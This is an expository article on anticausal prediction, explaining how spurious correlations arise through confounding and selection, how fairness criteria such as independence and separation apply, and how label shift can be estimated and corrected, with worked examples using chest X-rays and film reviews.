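# Anticausal learning and spurious correlation: fairness and robustness when the label causes the features

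## How a label can cause the features, and where spurious correlations come from

Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effects. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray does this, as does a program trained for the same task, because the infection affects how the image looks. Causal prediction is the reverse, predicting an effect from its causes.

A supervised learning program learns from examples that each pair an input, the features X, with a correct answer, the label Y. Training fits a predictor f(X) that estimates the label for new inputs, and the fitting procedure is the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) named the first case causal and the second anticausal. Its anticausal example is handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 (the label) produces the image of a 7 (the features).

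The direction of causation starts to matter when there is a third attribute, V, that should have no bearing on the answer, such as the patient's sex, the hospital or the genre of a film. If V and Y are associated in the training data, a predictor gains accuracy by picking up traces of V in the features. Such an association, which can change in other settings, is a spurious correlation, and a feature that V influences but Y does not becomes a shortcut. Robustness researchers want predictors that keep working when the association changes, while fairness researchers want predictors that treat the groups defined by V alike. Both constrain f(X) during training, and the suitable constraint depends on whether the label causes the features.

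### Predicting causes and predicting effects

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses pneumonia as its standard example and contrasts it with predicting heart disease from a person's environment. Environmental exposures raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure contributes to heart disease years later. Predicting heart disease from these exposures follows the causal direction, while predicting pneumonia from an X-ray means inferring a cause from its effects.

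*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers two tasks that predict a label from the text of a review. The same code could be used for both, but the causal direction differs. In the first task, the label is the star rating that goes with a film review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the rating counts as a cause of the text. In the second, the label is the number of "helpful" votes a product review has received. People vote after reading the review, so the votes are an effect of the text.

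Prediction tasks tend to be anticausal when the goal is to recover a fact that was already settled when the data were produced. Diagnosis from images is the clearest example. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020), a paper on correcting for confounding in anticausal prediction, likens the pattern of pixels in a brain scan to a symptom. Alzheimer's disease alters the brain and therefore the scan, much as Parkinson's disease produces the tremor that a motion sensor records. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) treat the physician's diagnosis as a cause of the narrative in clinical notes. The label also causes the text when a researcher gives people a label ("write a request to cancel a booking") and collects what they write.

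### What the label denotes

An image can be the effect of one label and the cause of another. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose a test that involves imagining a digital edit to the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label.

A photograph of a skin lesion can be labelled with a biopsy result for melanoma. That result comes from tissue, so changing the pixels would not alter it. The biopsy result is strictly another effect of the disease, but it is such a close stand-in that Castro and colleagues treat it as the cause of the lesion's appearance. In a routine examination, a dermatologist labels the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye. Editing the picture may change that label, so predicting it from the image is causal. The same is true of tumour outlines that radiologists draw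 on brain scans. A model trained on such outlines learns to reproduce how the annotators draw, including their biases, rather than the true extent of the tumour.

Language data follow the same pattern. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) determine the causal direction from how the data were collected. If someone produced Y from X, then X is typically the cause, and if someone produced X from Y, then Y typically is. The pairs below combine their examples with those of Castro and colleagues and Veitch and colleagues.

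| Input | Label that makes the task anticausal | Label that makes the task causal |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a skin lesion | Biopsy result | A dermatologist's judgement by eye |
| Review | The opinion the writer set out to express | "Helpful" votes from readers |
| Short text | The intent the writer stated before writing | The intent another person read into it |
| Question | An answer chosen first, with the question written to fit | An answer found for an existing question |
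| English sentence | The Spanish original behind it | Its translation into Spanish |

The causal direction is sometimes hard to determine. For example, in many medical datasets, the labels come from radiology reports. A report seems to be an effect of the image because the radiologist wrote it after looking at the image, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results, perhaps more heavily than on the image.

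The causal direction between a review and its star rating is also less clear than it seems. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish a reviewer who settles on a rating and then justifies it, a reviewer who writes out the pros and cons and then arrives at a rating, and an outside annotator who guesses the rating from the text. The label causes the words only when the reviewer rates first. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart using the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience follow its most intense moment and its last one. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in 34,851 Yelp reviews. If the star rating was closer to the average over all sentences, they classed the review as written first; if it was closer to the average of the peak and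 the end, they classed the rating as first. They classed 56% of the reviews as written first and 44% as rated first. In a collection of app reviews, the figures were 39% and 61%. The procedure forces every review into one of the two classes, and the results were not checked with the reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular dataset, but they make it hard to assume that the causal direction is the same for all reviews.

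Researchers still have to judge whether a task is causal or anticausal, and their judgments are open to argument. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, classify predicting a film's genre from its plot description as anticausal. They classify predicting a news article's topic as causal, reasoning that the article's content determines its category. But a newspaper's sports desk settles the topic before the article is written, so the topic arguably causes the content.

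When a case is unclear, the first step is to establish whether the features or the label existed earlier, and the second is to establish whether the person who produced the later one worked from the earlier one. If a common cause produced each separately, neither caused the other, and researchers often treat the task as if it were anticausal. It also helps to know who assigned the label, what they could see when they assigned it, and how cases got into the dataset. Much of this can't be reconstructed from the finished data, so *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect language data record the causal direction during collection, for each pair if the directions are mixed.

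### Common causes, selection and colliders

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association between its two ends, and blocked otherwise. Conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at cases where it has a particular value, can block a path or open one.

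In a chain such as exposure → blood pressure → heart disease, the path is open, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks it. If this is the only path between the exposure and the disease, then among people with the same blood pressure, knowing the exposure doesn't help predict the disease.

The arrows run outwards from a common cause, or confounder, as in A ← B → C. Feder and colleagues describe a program that reads diagnoses from clinical notes pooled from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how they format their notes, including the boilerplate at the top. Formatting therefore predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data but not within any single hospital, because conditioning on the hospital blocks the path.

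With a common effect, or collider, two arrows point into the same variable, as in A → B ← C. This path is initially blocked, and conditioning on B opens it. Suppose, in an example from Veitch and colleagues, that a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then horror films in the dataset will have better ratings than romantic comedies, even if the genres are equally good overall. Selecting films this way unintentionally conditions on a common effect, because both genre and quality affect whether a film is included.

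Selection of this kind and confounding are the two usual sources of spurious correlation. Selection can create one only if inclusion in the data depends on both of the correlated variables. A rule that depends only on the label, such as including every pneumonia patient and half of the healthy people, changes how common the disease is in the data but doesn't change the share of women among the sick or among the healthy.

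Grunenwald and colleagues add a third mechanism, in which the label generates an irrelevant feature. They simulate it by inserting a meaningless word throughout each text, chosen so that it usually matches the label. Although the label does cause this feature, the feature is unreliable because the rule matching words to labels can change. The rest of this section covers confounding and selection.

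### The anticausal graph and the label-relevant features

In Makar and D'Amour's graph for pneumonia, arrows run into the X-ray X from both the disease Y and the patient's sex V. A dashed double-headed arrow between Y and V means that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Making a patient ill would not change the patient's sex, and being a woman is assumed not to cause pneumonia. The correlation comes from some common cause or selection rule.

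One more node sits between Y and X. The disease affects the image only through the label-relevant features, X*, which here are the signs of pneumonia in the lungs. V has no effect on X*, and a function e(X) could in principle extract X* from the image, though nobody knows this function. The graph amounts to a recipe for producing the data. The joint distribution is

P(Y) · P(V|Y) · P(X*|Y) · P(X|X*,V),

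and only the factor P(V|Y) carries the spurious correlation. Change it and leave the rest alone, and the result is another hospital where the disease looks the same but strikes a different mix of men and women.

Two paths connect X* with V. Conditioning on Y blocks the path through the disease, X* ← Y ↔ V. The path through the image, X* → X ← V, is blocked unless we condition on X, because X is a collider. X* and V are therefore independent given Y. Among patients with pneumonia, its signs are distributed the same way in women and men, and the same is true among patients without it. In the whole population, X* and V are associated only because the disease is more common in one group.

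The weak point is the assumption that V does not affect X*. Makar and D'Amour find it plausible for sex and pneumonia, since the two interact little in the image. They give heart conditions as a counterexample, because the same condition produces very different electrocardiograms in children and adults, so age changes the signs themselves. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same graph to short biographies. A person's occupation determines the job duties in the text, and gender determines the names and pronouns. The assumption is reasonable there too, as long as men and women in the same occupation describe their work alike.

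### Independence, separation and a distance between groups

Independence is one of two fairness criteria that recur in this literature. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, written f(X) ⊥ V. In the pneumonia case, women's scores must have the same distribution as men's. People usually check a simpler consequence, demographic parity, which is that the two groups have the same average score.

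Separation requires a model's scores f(X) to have the same distribution in each group V among cases with the same true label Y, written f(X) ⊥ V | Y. For example, women and men with pneumonia must have the same distribution of scores, and so must healthy women and men. Equalized odds, the usual measure of separation, compares the groups' average scores within each class.

Averages can agree while distributions differ. One group might get 0.5 for everybody and the other a mixture of 0.1 and 0.9. To enforce the full criteria, researchers need a measure of distance between whole distributions, and a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Take a function ω that assigns a number to each possible score, average it over both distributions, and subtract. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class can produce:

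MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω of ( E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω] ).

If the class contained only the score and its negative, the MMD would be the difference in means. The usual class is much larger and comes from a kernel, a formula for how similar two points are. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The squared MMD is also easy to estimate from samples, as the sum of the average similarities within each group minus twice the average similarity across groups.

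Training adds the MMD to the prediction error as a penalty, with a weight that sets how strictly it applies. A marginal penalty measures the MMD between the two groups over all cases, and reducing it to zero gives independence. A conditional penalty sums the MMDs between the groups within each label class, and reducing it to zero gives separation.

### A worked example: one film, two probabilities

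In a training set that Makar and D'Amour built from the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. They produced this skew by leaving out healthy women. Out of every 1,000 patients, 270 are sick women, 30 are sick men, 70 are healthy women and 630 are healthy men. Based on sex alone, the probability of pneumonia is 79% for a woman and just under 5% for a man.

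Now take a film whose label-relevant features are ambiguous, so that P(Y=1|X*) = 0.5. The most accurate predictor on these data also uses the patient's sex, which it can infer from the image. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Because X* and V are independent given Y, their evidence multiplies, and on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health) it adds:

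log-odds given X* and V = log-odds given X* + log [ P(V|Y=1) / P(V|Y=0) ].

Matton and colleagues derive the same formula for language models. The last term is constant within each group. It is log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, about 2.2, for a woman and log(0.1/0.9), about −2.2, for a man. If the signs of disease alone give a probability of 0.5, their log-odds are zero, so adding the last term makes the odds 9 to 1 for the woman and 1 to 9 for the man, which are probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same signs.

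The shift is the same size for all films, but its effect on the probability depends on how clear the film is. A woman whose features give only 0.1 ends up at 0.5, the same as a man whose features give 0.9. If the man's features give 0.999, he still gets 0.99. This fits the results on small artificial datasets in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023). When simple features separated the classes cleanly, models trained in the ordinary way did not use the spurious attribute until about 99% of the training points carried the correlation. Those datasets contain two-dimensional points, which are much simpler than X-rays, but both the results and the arithmetic suggest that a shortcut does most of its damage in doubtful cases.

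In the training data, 0.9 and 0.1 are the correct frequencies, as a count of 100 patients with the ambiguous film shows. The right-hand column gives the count in a hospital where the association is reversed, with women making up 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The disease's prevalence and appearance are unchanged.

| Patients with the ambiguous film | Training data | Association reversed |
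|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 45 | 5 |
| Healthy women | 5 | 45 |
| Men with pneumonia | 5 | 45 |
| Healthy men | 45 | 5 |

If the predictor diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability exceeds one half, it classifies 90 of these patients correctly in the training data and 10 in the other hospital, where it diagnoses pneumonia in 45 healthy women and misses it in 45 sick men. A predictor that used X* alone would assign every one of these patients a probability of 0.5, which is uninformative but equally accurate in both hospitals.

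Using sex as a shortcut can make predictions worse even if its association with the disease does not fully reverse. Logarithmic loss, which gives confident errors a large penalty, shows this. For these films, the predictor that uses sex has a loss of 0.33 on the training data and 2.08 after the reversal, while the loss for X* alone stays at 0.69. The two losses are equal when women make up about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. When the skew is weaker than that, using sex increases the loss, even if sex is still associated with the disease in the same direction as in training.

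With the same numbers, a predictor can satisfy one fairness criterion and violate another. The predictor that uses sex violates separation, because it gives a sick woman with the ambiguous film a score of 0.9 and a sick man with the same film 0.1. A predictor based on X* alone satisfies separation, because X* has the same distribution in women and men once the true label is fixed. But it violates independence. Suppose it gives sick people an average score of 0.65 and healthy people 0.15, whatever their sex. Women in the training data then average 0.55 and men 0.17, because a much larger share of the women are ill.

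## Unlabelled data and changing class frequencies (2009 to 2018)

In the example of the two hospitals, pneumonia was equally common in both, and only its association with the patient's sex differed. Early research on causal direction in machine learning studied a simpler case without V, with only features X and a label Y. In this case, the distribution of X or of Y differs between the training data and the data on which people use the predictor.

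### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how much people smoke, but not the risk for someone who smokes a given amount.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Storkey's example is a spam filter. If the share of spam rises, but spam and ordinary mail each keep their usual wording, a message with a given wording is more likely to be spam than before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. Pneumonia patients cough during an epidemic much as they do at other times, but a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia. A doctor who assumed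 covariate shift would keep the old probability of pneumonia given a cough, and would underestimate the risk.

The causal graph explains why covariate shift suits causal prediction. Let D be the setting the data come from, and suppose that D influences the features X. If the label Y also influences them, X is a collider (D → X ← Y), and conditioning on X opens the path between D and Y. The same features then imply different label probabilities in different settings. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) conclude in *Semi-Generative Modelling* that assuming covariate shift means tacitly treating every feature as a cause of the label, at least when the change in P(X) has an external cause and doesn't come from sample selection.

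This mistake is easy to miss because most classifiers estimate P(Y|X) directly, and Storkey notes that they can do so very well on an anticausal task as long as nothing changes. High accuracy on held-out data from the same source is therefore no evidence that P(Y|X) will stay the same after a shift.

Even in causal prediction, a change in P(X) can change which model fits best while P(Y|X) stays fixed. If the true relationship is a curve and the model is a straight line, the line that fits best where most of the training points lie may fit badly where the new ones lie. Giving more weight to training points that resemble the new ones can help.

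### A mechanism that carries no information about its input

Schölkopf and colleagues derived the difference between the two directions from one assumption, the independence of mechanism and input. The mechanism, P(effect|cause), is the process that turns a cause into an effect. They assume it contains no information about the input, P(cause), and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. One of their examples is the splicing of genetic sequences in cells, whose basic machinery may work the same way across species even though the sequences differ.

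"Independence" here is a relation between two distributions, and the cause and effect themselves are still correlated. Jin and colleagues illustrate it with one person who writes questions and another who answers them. Either could be replaced without affecting how the other works. The assumption fails when the question writer is a teacher who knows the pupil and adjusts the questions to suit them.

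In the backward direction the independence usually fails, because P(effect) and P(cause|effect) both depend on the mechanism and on how common each cause is. In an example adapted from Schölkopf and colleagues, Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and X is Y plus an error spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. When Y is 0.5, X is 0.5 on average, whatever the distribution of Y. The best guess of Y from X, however, depends on that distribution. If X is 0.5, Y lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the best guess is 0.5. In a population where Y is never below 0.5, the same X means that Y lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the best guess rises to 0.55, although the process that produces X from Y has not changed.

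In causal prediction, P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so it should stay the same when P(X) changes. In anticausal prediction, the mechanism is P(X|Y), so P(X) changes only if P(Y), P(X|Y) or both change, and this will generally alter P(Y|X) too.

The second consequence concerns semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled examples provide information about P(X) only. In causal prediction, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so they should be useless however many there are. In anticausal prediction with two classes,

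P(X) = P(Y=1) · P(X|Y=1) + P(Y=0) · P(X|Y=0).

The unlabelled data are a mixture of the two classes. If a blood measurement has one cluster of values in sick people and another in healthy people, the clusters are visible without any diagnoses, and a few labelled patients are enough to show which is which. Unlabelled data may also help when an unobserved common cause links X and Y.

The prediction fits assumptions that researchers on semi-supervised learning were already making. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) cites the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster share a label. He also cites a theorem about co-training, a method that learns from two sets of features. The theorem requires the two sets to be independent given the label, as one would expect if the label causes both.

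Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, turned the argument into a theorem for models with a fixed number of parameters. The theorem describes how much the logarithmic loss of a predictor exceeds the lowest possible loss when the predictor is learned from m labelled and n unlabelled examples from the same distribution. In causal prediction, this excess shrinks in proportion to k/m, where k is the number of values the features can take. In anticausal prediction, it shrinks in proportion to (k′+1)/(m+n), where k′ is the number of classes. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the denominator is 100 for causal prediction and 10,100 for anticausal prediction.

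The theorem requires the strong conditions that the form of the distributions is known and that the mixture can be split into classes in only one way. Some mixtures of binary variables fail the second condition. Even when it holds, unlabelled data alone can't determine which cluster belongs to which label. The theorem also assumes that cause and mechanism are independent, so it can't show whether real data have that property.

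Many practical tasks mix the two directions. A doctor may predict a disease from risk factors such as smoking, which are causes, together with symptoms, which are effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that unlabelled patients can help here, because the disease is the link between their risk factors and their symptoms. Writing X_C for the causes and X_E for the effects,

P(X_E|X_C) = Σ_y P(y|X_C) · P(X_E|y).

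Estimating the left side requires no diagnoses, and both factors on the right are parts of the predictor. In simulated data that fitted this graph, using the unlabelled cases significantly reduced classification errors.

### Tests of the prediction about unlabelled data

Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' published results without running new experiments. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and compared how much semi-supervised learning had helped in each group.

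The first collection had eight benchmark datasets, each with 100 labelled examples. Semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and gave no significant improvement on the only causal dataset. Some of the methods had access to the test inputs during training, which could improve their results whatever the causal direction.

The second collection avoided that problem. It covered six kinds of classifier, each with and without self-training, on 26 datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive. In self-training, a model labels the unlabelled examples and then learns from those labels. Self-training reduced errors on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets but did not significantly reduce them on the three causal ones.

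The third collection, of 31 regression datasets, gave the clearest result. Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of the datasets anticausal and nine causal, and left out the other 15 as unclear. Semi-supervised learning reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided version of their test can give. Failing to find an effect in nine datasets is weak evidence that there is none. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not test whether the two groups differed.

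The main weakness is the sorting of the datasets, which Schölkopf and colleagues call subjective, although they sorted the regression datasets before analysing them. Their rule for classification datasets also favoured the anticausal or confounded group, because a single feature that was an effect of the label, or that shared an unobserved cause with it, could put a dataset there. A gain in that group therefore doesn't show that anticausal features were responsible.

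In a larger survey of published results on language tasks, Jin and colleagues found that semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04% in 55 causal cases and 1.70% in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). Results in the causal group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23, so unlabelled data helped noticeably in some causal tasks and hurt performance in others. The two groups also differ in more than causal direction. Jin and colleagues class parsing and summarization as causal and review sentiment as anticausal, but writing a summary is a very different task from choosing a label. Sentiment may not belong in the anticausal group, given the evidence that many reviewers write first and rate afterwards. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias and of uneven research effort across tasks.

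To control the causal direction, they also built an artificial task. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added random noise to whichever version they chose as the effect. Unlabelled data raised BLEU, a score for overlap with the correct text, by 38 points in the anticausal direction and by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction. The design may have produced much of this gap, because recovering the cause partly meant removing noise from a text, and the semi-supervised method also worked by removing noise.

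Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption directly. If a cause and its mechanism share no information, compressing the cause first and the effect second should take fewer bits than the reverse order. They tried this on six sets of translations where they knew which text was the original, and the causal order took fewer bits in five. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order. The exception was French originals with English translations, where the causal order took 759 kilobits and the reverse order took 703. They had no reliable way to test these differences for statistical significance.

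Evidence for the first consequence, that P(Y|X) stays the same when P(X) changes only in causal prediction, is less direct. Jin and colleagues compared published gains from domain adaptation, meaning further training on a few labelled examples from the new setting. The average gain was 5.18 in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They took this as support, but that interpretation is questionable because they measured gains over a model with no adaptation. If P(Y|X) had stayed the same in the causal cases, that model should already have done well, and adaptation should have added little.

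Later accounts rely largely on the same evidence. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) supports the prediction with the surveys from 2012 and 2021. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the 2021 conclusions and suggests applying them to translation by marking each training input with its causal direction, so that the model can treat originals and translations differently.

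### Correcting for new class frequencies

In anticausal prediction, unlabelled data can also show that the class frequencies have changed, and a simple formula then corrects the predictions.

Write P for the training distribution and P′ for the new one. By Bayes' rule, P(x|y) = P(y|x)P(x)/P(y). Label shift means that P′(x|y) = P(x|y), so

P′(y|x) = P(x|y) · P′(y) / P′(x) = P(y|x) · [P′(y)/P(y)] · [P(x)/P′(x)].

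The last factor is the same for every label and cancels when we compare labels. For a disease, what remains is

new odds = old odds × (new odds of the disease in the population ÷ old odds of the disease in the population).

Suppose 30% of the training patients are ill and 20% of the new ones are. The odds of illness fall from 0.3/0.7 to 0.2/0.8, so we multiply every patient's odds by 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which fall to 0.58, so the new score is about 0.37. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.84. A patient now needs an old score above about 0.63 to be more likely ill than well. The calculation assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence, so that, for example, about half of the training patients with a score of 0.5 really were ill.

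The same correction works when researchers change the class frequencies on purpose, because selection that depends only on the label leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Knowing the true prevalence is enough to apply the correction.

### Estimating class frequencies without labels

The new prevalence is usually unknown. Lipton and colleagues imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. Something has changed, but the true rate may not be 5%, because the classifier misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones.

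Under label shift those error rates stay the same. The classifier's output depends only on X, and X has the same distribution within each class as before. The hospital can therefore measure the error rates on old labelled patients and use them on new ones. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick people (its true-positive rate) and 20% of healthy people (its false-positive rate). If a share π of the new patients is ill, the share it flags is

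0.8π + 0.2(1 − π).

If the classifier flags 32% of new patients, then 0.2 + 0.6π = 0.32, so the prevalence π is 0.2. At the training prevalence of 30%, it would have flagged 38%. The hospital now has the 20% prevalence needed for the correction in the previous example, without having diagnosed any of the new patients.

For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues replace the two error rates with a confusion matrix C, whose entries are the shares of training cases with each combination of predicted and true label. Let μ list the frequency of each predicted label in the new data, and let w list the ratios P′(y)/P(y). Then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. One can then correct the scores as above or retrain the classifier with each example weighted by the ratio for its label. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier, after setting any negative estimates to zero.

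The method makes three assumptions:

- P(X|Y) is the same in the old and new data.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, so an entirely new disease would defeat it.
- The matrix C is invertible, which for two classes means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. In the two-class case, the estimate's sampling error is the error in the flagged share divided by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 new patients and rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error of the prevalence is about 2.5 percentage points. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 16 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. These figures ignore the error from measuring the rates on a limited number of old patients.

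Storkey describes a Bayesian alternative for estimating the frequencies. It starts with a range of plausible values for P(Y) and averages the predictions they lead to, giving more weight to values that better explain the new features. If most new messages contain typical spam words, for example, a spam rate of zero becomes very unlikely. This approach requires an explicit model of P(X|Y), which is hard to obtain for images. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) calls label shift "target shift". Its method chooses class weights that make the reweighted training features as similar as possible to the new features, as measured by the kernel distance used in the MMD.

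Lipton and colleagues compared their method with the kernel method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Theirs became accurate faster as the amount of data grew. The kernel method's computing time rises with the cube of the number of examples, and they could run it on no more than about 8,000. They also tested their own method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In all these experiments they created the shift by resampling the classes, which guarantees the method's main assumption, that P(X|Y) stays fixed. The method worked under that assumption, but the experiments did not test how often it is true in practice.

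The idea is much older than machine learning researchers' interest in it. Tasche (2023) traces research on estimating class frequencies under this kind of shift back to Gart and Buck's 1966 work on screening tests in epidemiology. Lipton and colleagues learned of that work only after submitting their paper.

### When the association with V changes too

The estimate fails if P(X|Y) changes. A new scanner can cause this, or patients who arrive at a later stage of the disease. A change in the spurious correlation also does it, even when the disease and the scanner are the same as before. Within each class, the features are a blend over the values of V:

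P(X|Y) = Σ_v P(X|Y, V=v) · P(V=v|Y).

If the share of women among sick patients changes, the X-rays of sick patients change overall, even though those of sick women and those of sick men each look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly when unobserved variables affect both X and Y.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the classifier in the example relies partly on sex, and women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in its training data. It flags 85% of sick women, 35% of sick men, 65% of healthy women and 15% of healthy men. Averaged over the training patients, the rates are the same as before, 0.8 for the sick and 0.2 for the healthy. The table shows the classifier applied in three hospitals where the true prevalence is 20%.

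| Women among the sick / the healthy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10%, as in training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 20% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% | 40% |
| 10% / 90% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 56% | 60% |

In the second hospital, the estimated prevalence is twice the true value, and the correction raises scores when the fall in prevalence should have lowered them. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.61. Using the true prevalence would not fix the scores either, because each still reflects the old association between sex and disease.

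The flagged share can't reveal the problem, because almost any flagged share is consistent with some prevalence. Lipton and colleagues propose a check that uses more of the features. They reweight the training data to the estimated class frequencies, then again use a kernel to measure whether the result resembles the new data. In the second hospital, reweighting to a prevalence of 40% produces a sample that is 42% women, but 50% of the actual patients are women. With enough cases, the check would detect this discrepancy if the features it uses reveal sex.

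If the hospital records sex, it can estimate the prevalence separately for women and men. Label shift holds within each sex as long as P(X|Y,V) is unchanged. In the second hospital the classifier flags 69% of women, and its true and false positive rates for women are 0.85 and 0.65, which gives the correct prevalence of 20%. The estimates are less precise, because the two rates are now only 0.2 apart and each estimate uses half of the patients.

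Zhang and colleagues also allowed P(X|Y) to change, by letting the features in each class shift and stretch. *Multisource Domain Adaptation* says this may be too restrictive. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues looked instead for parts of the features that stay the same within each class after such an adjustment. Shifting and stretching poorly describes what happens when V's association with Y changes, because the images of women and of men stay the same and only their proportions change.

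The estimates in the table go wrong because the classifier's error rates differ between the sexes. A classifier that flagged 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both sexes would flag 32% of patients in all three hospitals, so the estimate would be 20% in each. For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, separation requires the error rate within each true class to be the same for both sexes.

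## Representations meant to stay the same across domains (from 2013)

Correcting a classifier's scores after training works only if its error rates within each class stay the same in the new hospital. Researchers also try to build in that stability during training, using data from several domains, which are the settings that data come from, such as hospitals, cameras or years. A neural network turns the input X into a list of numbers φ(X), called a representation, and a simpler classifier w predicts the label from those numbers. Researchers want φ(X) to be invariant, meaning that some property of it stays the same in every domain D.

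Researchers have disagreed about which property should stay the same across domains. The main candidates are the distribution of the representation φ(X), the causal relationship between the features and the label, and the best classifier to use with φ(X). In anticausal data, a sensible requirement should at least allow the label-relevant features X*, because the label (here, a disease) produces them in the same way in every domain. Several well-known methods exclude X* when the class frequencies P(Y) differ between domains.

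### The same distribution in every domain

Marginal matching gives φ(X) the same distribution in every domain, written φ(X) ⊥ D. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf published a method for learning invariant features in 2013. Some later methods penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between domains. Other later methods, called adversarial methods, train one network to predict the domain from φ(X) and another to learn features that make those predictions wrong.

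The reasoning behind these methods comes from a 2007 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Sampling error aside, a classifier's error in a new domain is at most the sum of three terms: its error in the training domain, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve in the two domains. Matching methods reduce the first two terms, but *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that they can raise the third.

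Their example has a single feature x. In the first domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the second, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. The rule "1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either domain. Adding 1 to every x in the first domain and subtracting 1 in the second spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1. The feature's distributions then match perfectly, but a value of 0.7 means label 1 in the first domain and label 0 in the second. For any classifier that uses the matched feature, the error rates in the two domains sum to 1.

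This example is contrived, but differences in class frequencies cause a similar problem in ordinary data. Suppose 30% of patients in hospital A have pneumonia and 60% in hospital B. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both, any classifier based on it flags the same share of patients, q, in both. When a share p of patients is ill and the classifier flags a share q, it must misclassify at least |p − q| of them. Therefore

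error in A + error in B ≥ |0.3 − q| + |0.6 − q| ≥ 0.3.

If the classifier flags 30% of patients, it can be perfect in A, but it makes at least 30% errors in B. If it flags 45%, it makes at least 15% errors in each. Clearer X-rays would not lower these minimums. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound for groups of people instead of hospitals in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, as a limit on predictors that satisfy independence. The bound that Zhao and colleagues derived for domains also covers imperfect matching, but it is much looser, giving about 0.03 with perfect matching at these prevalences.

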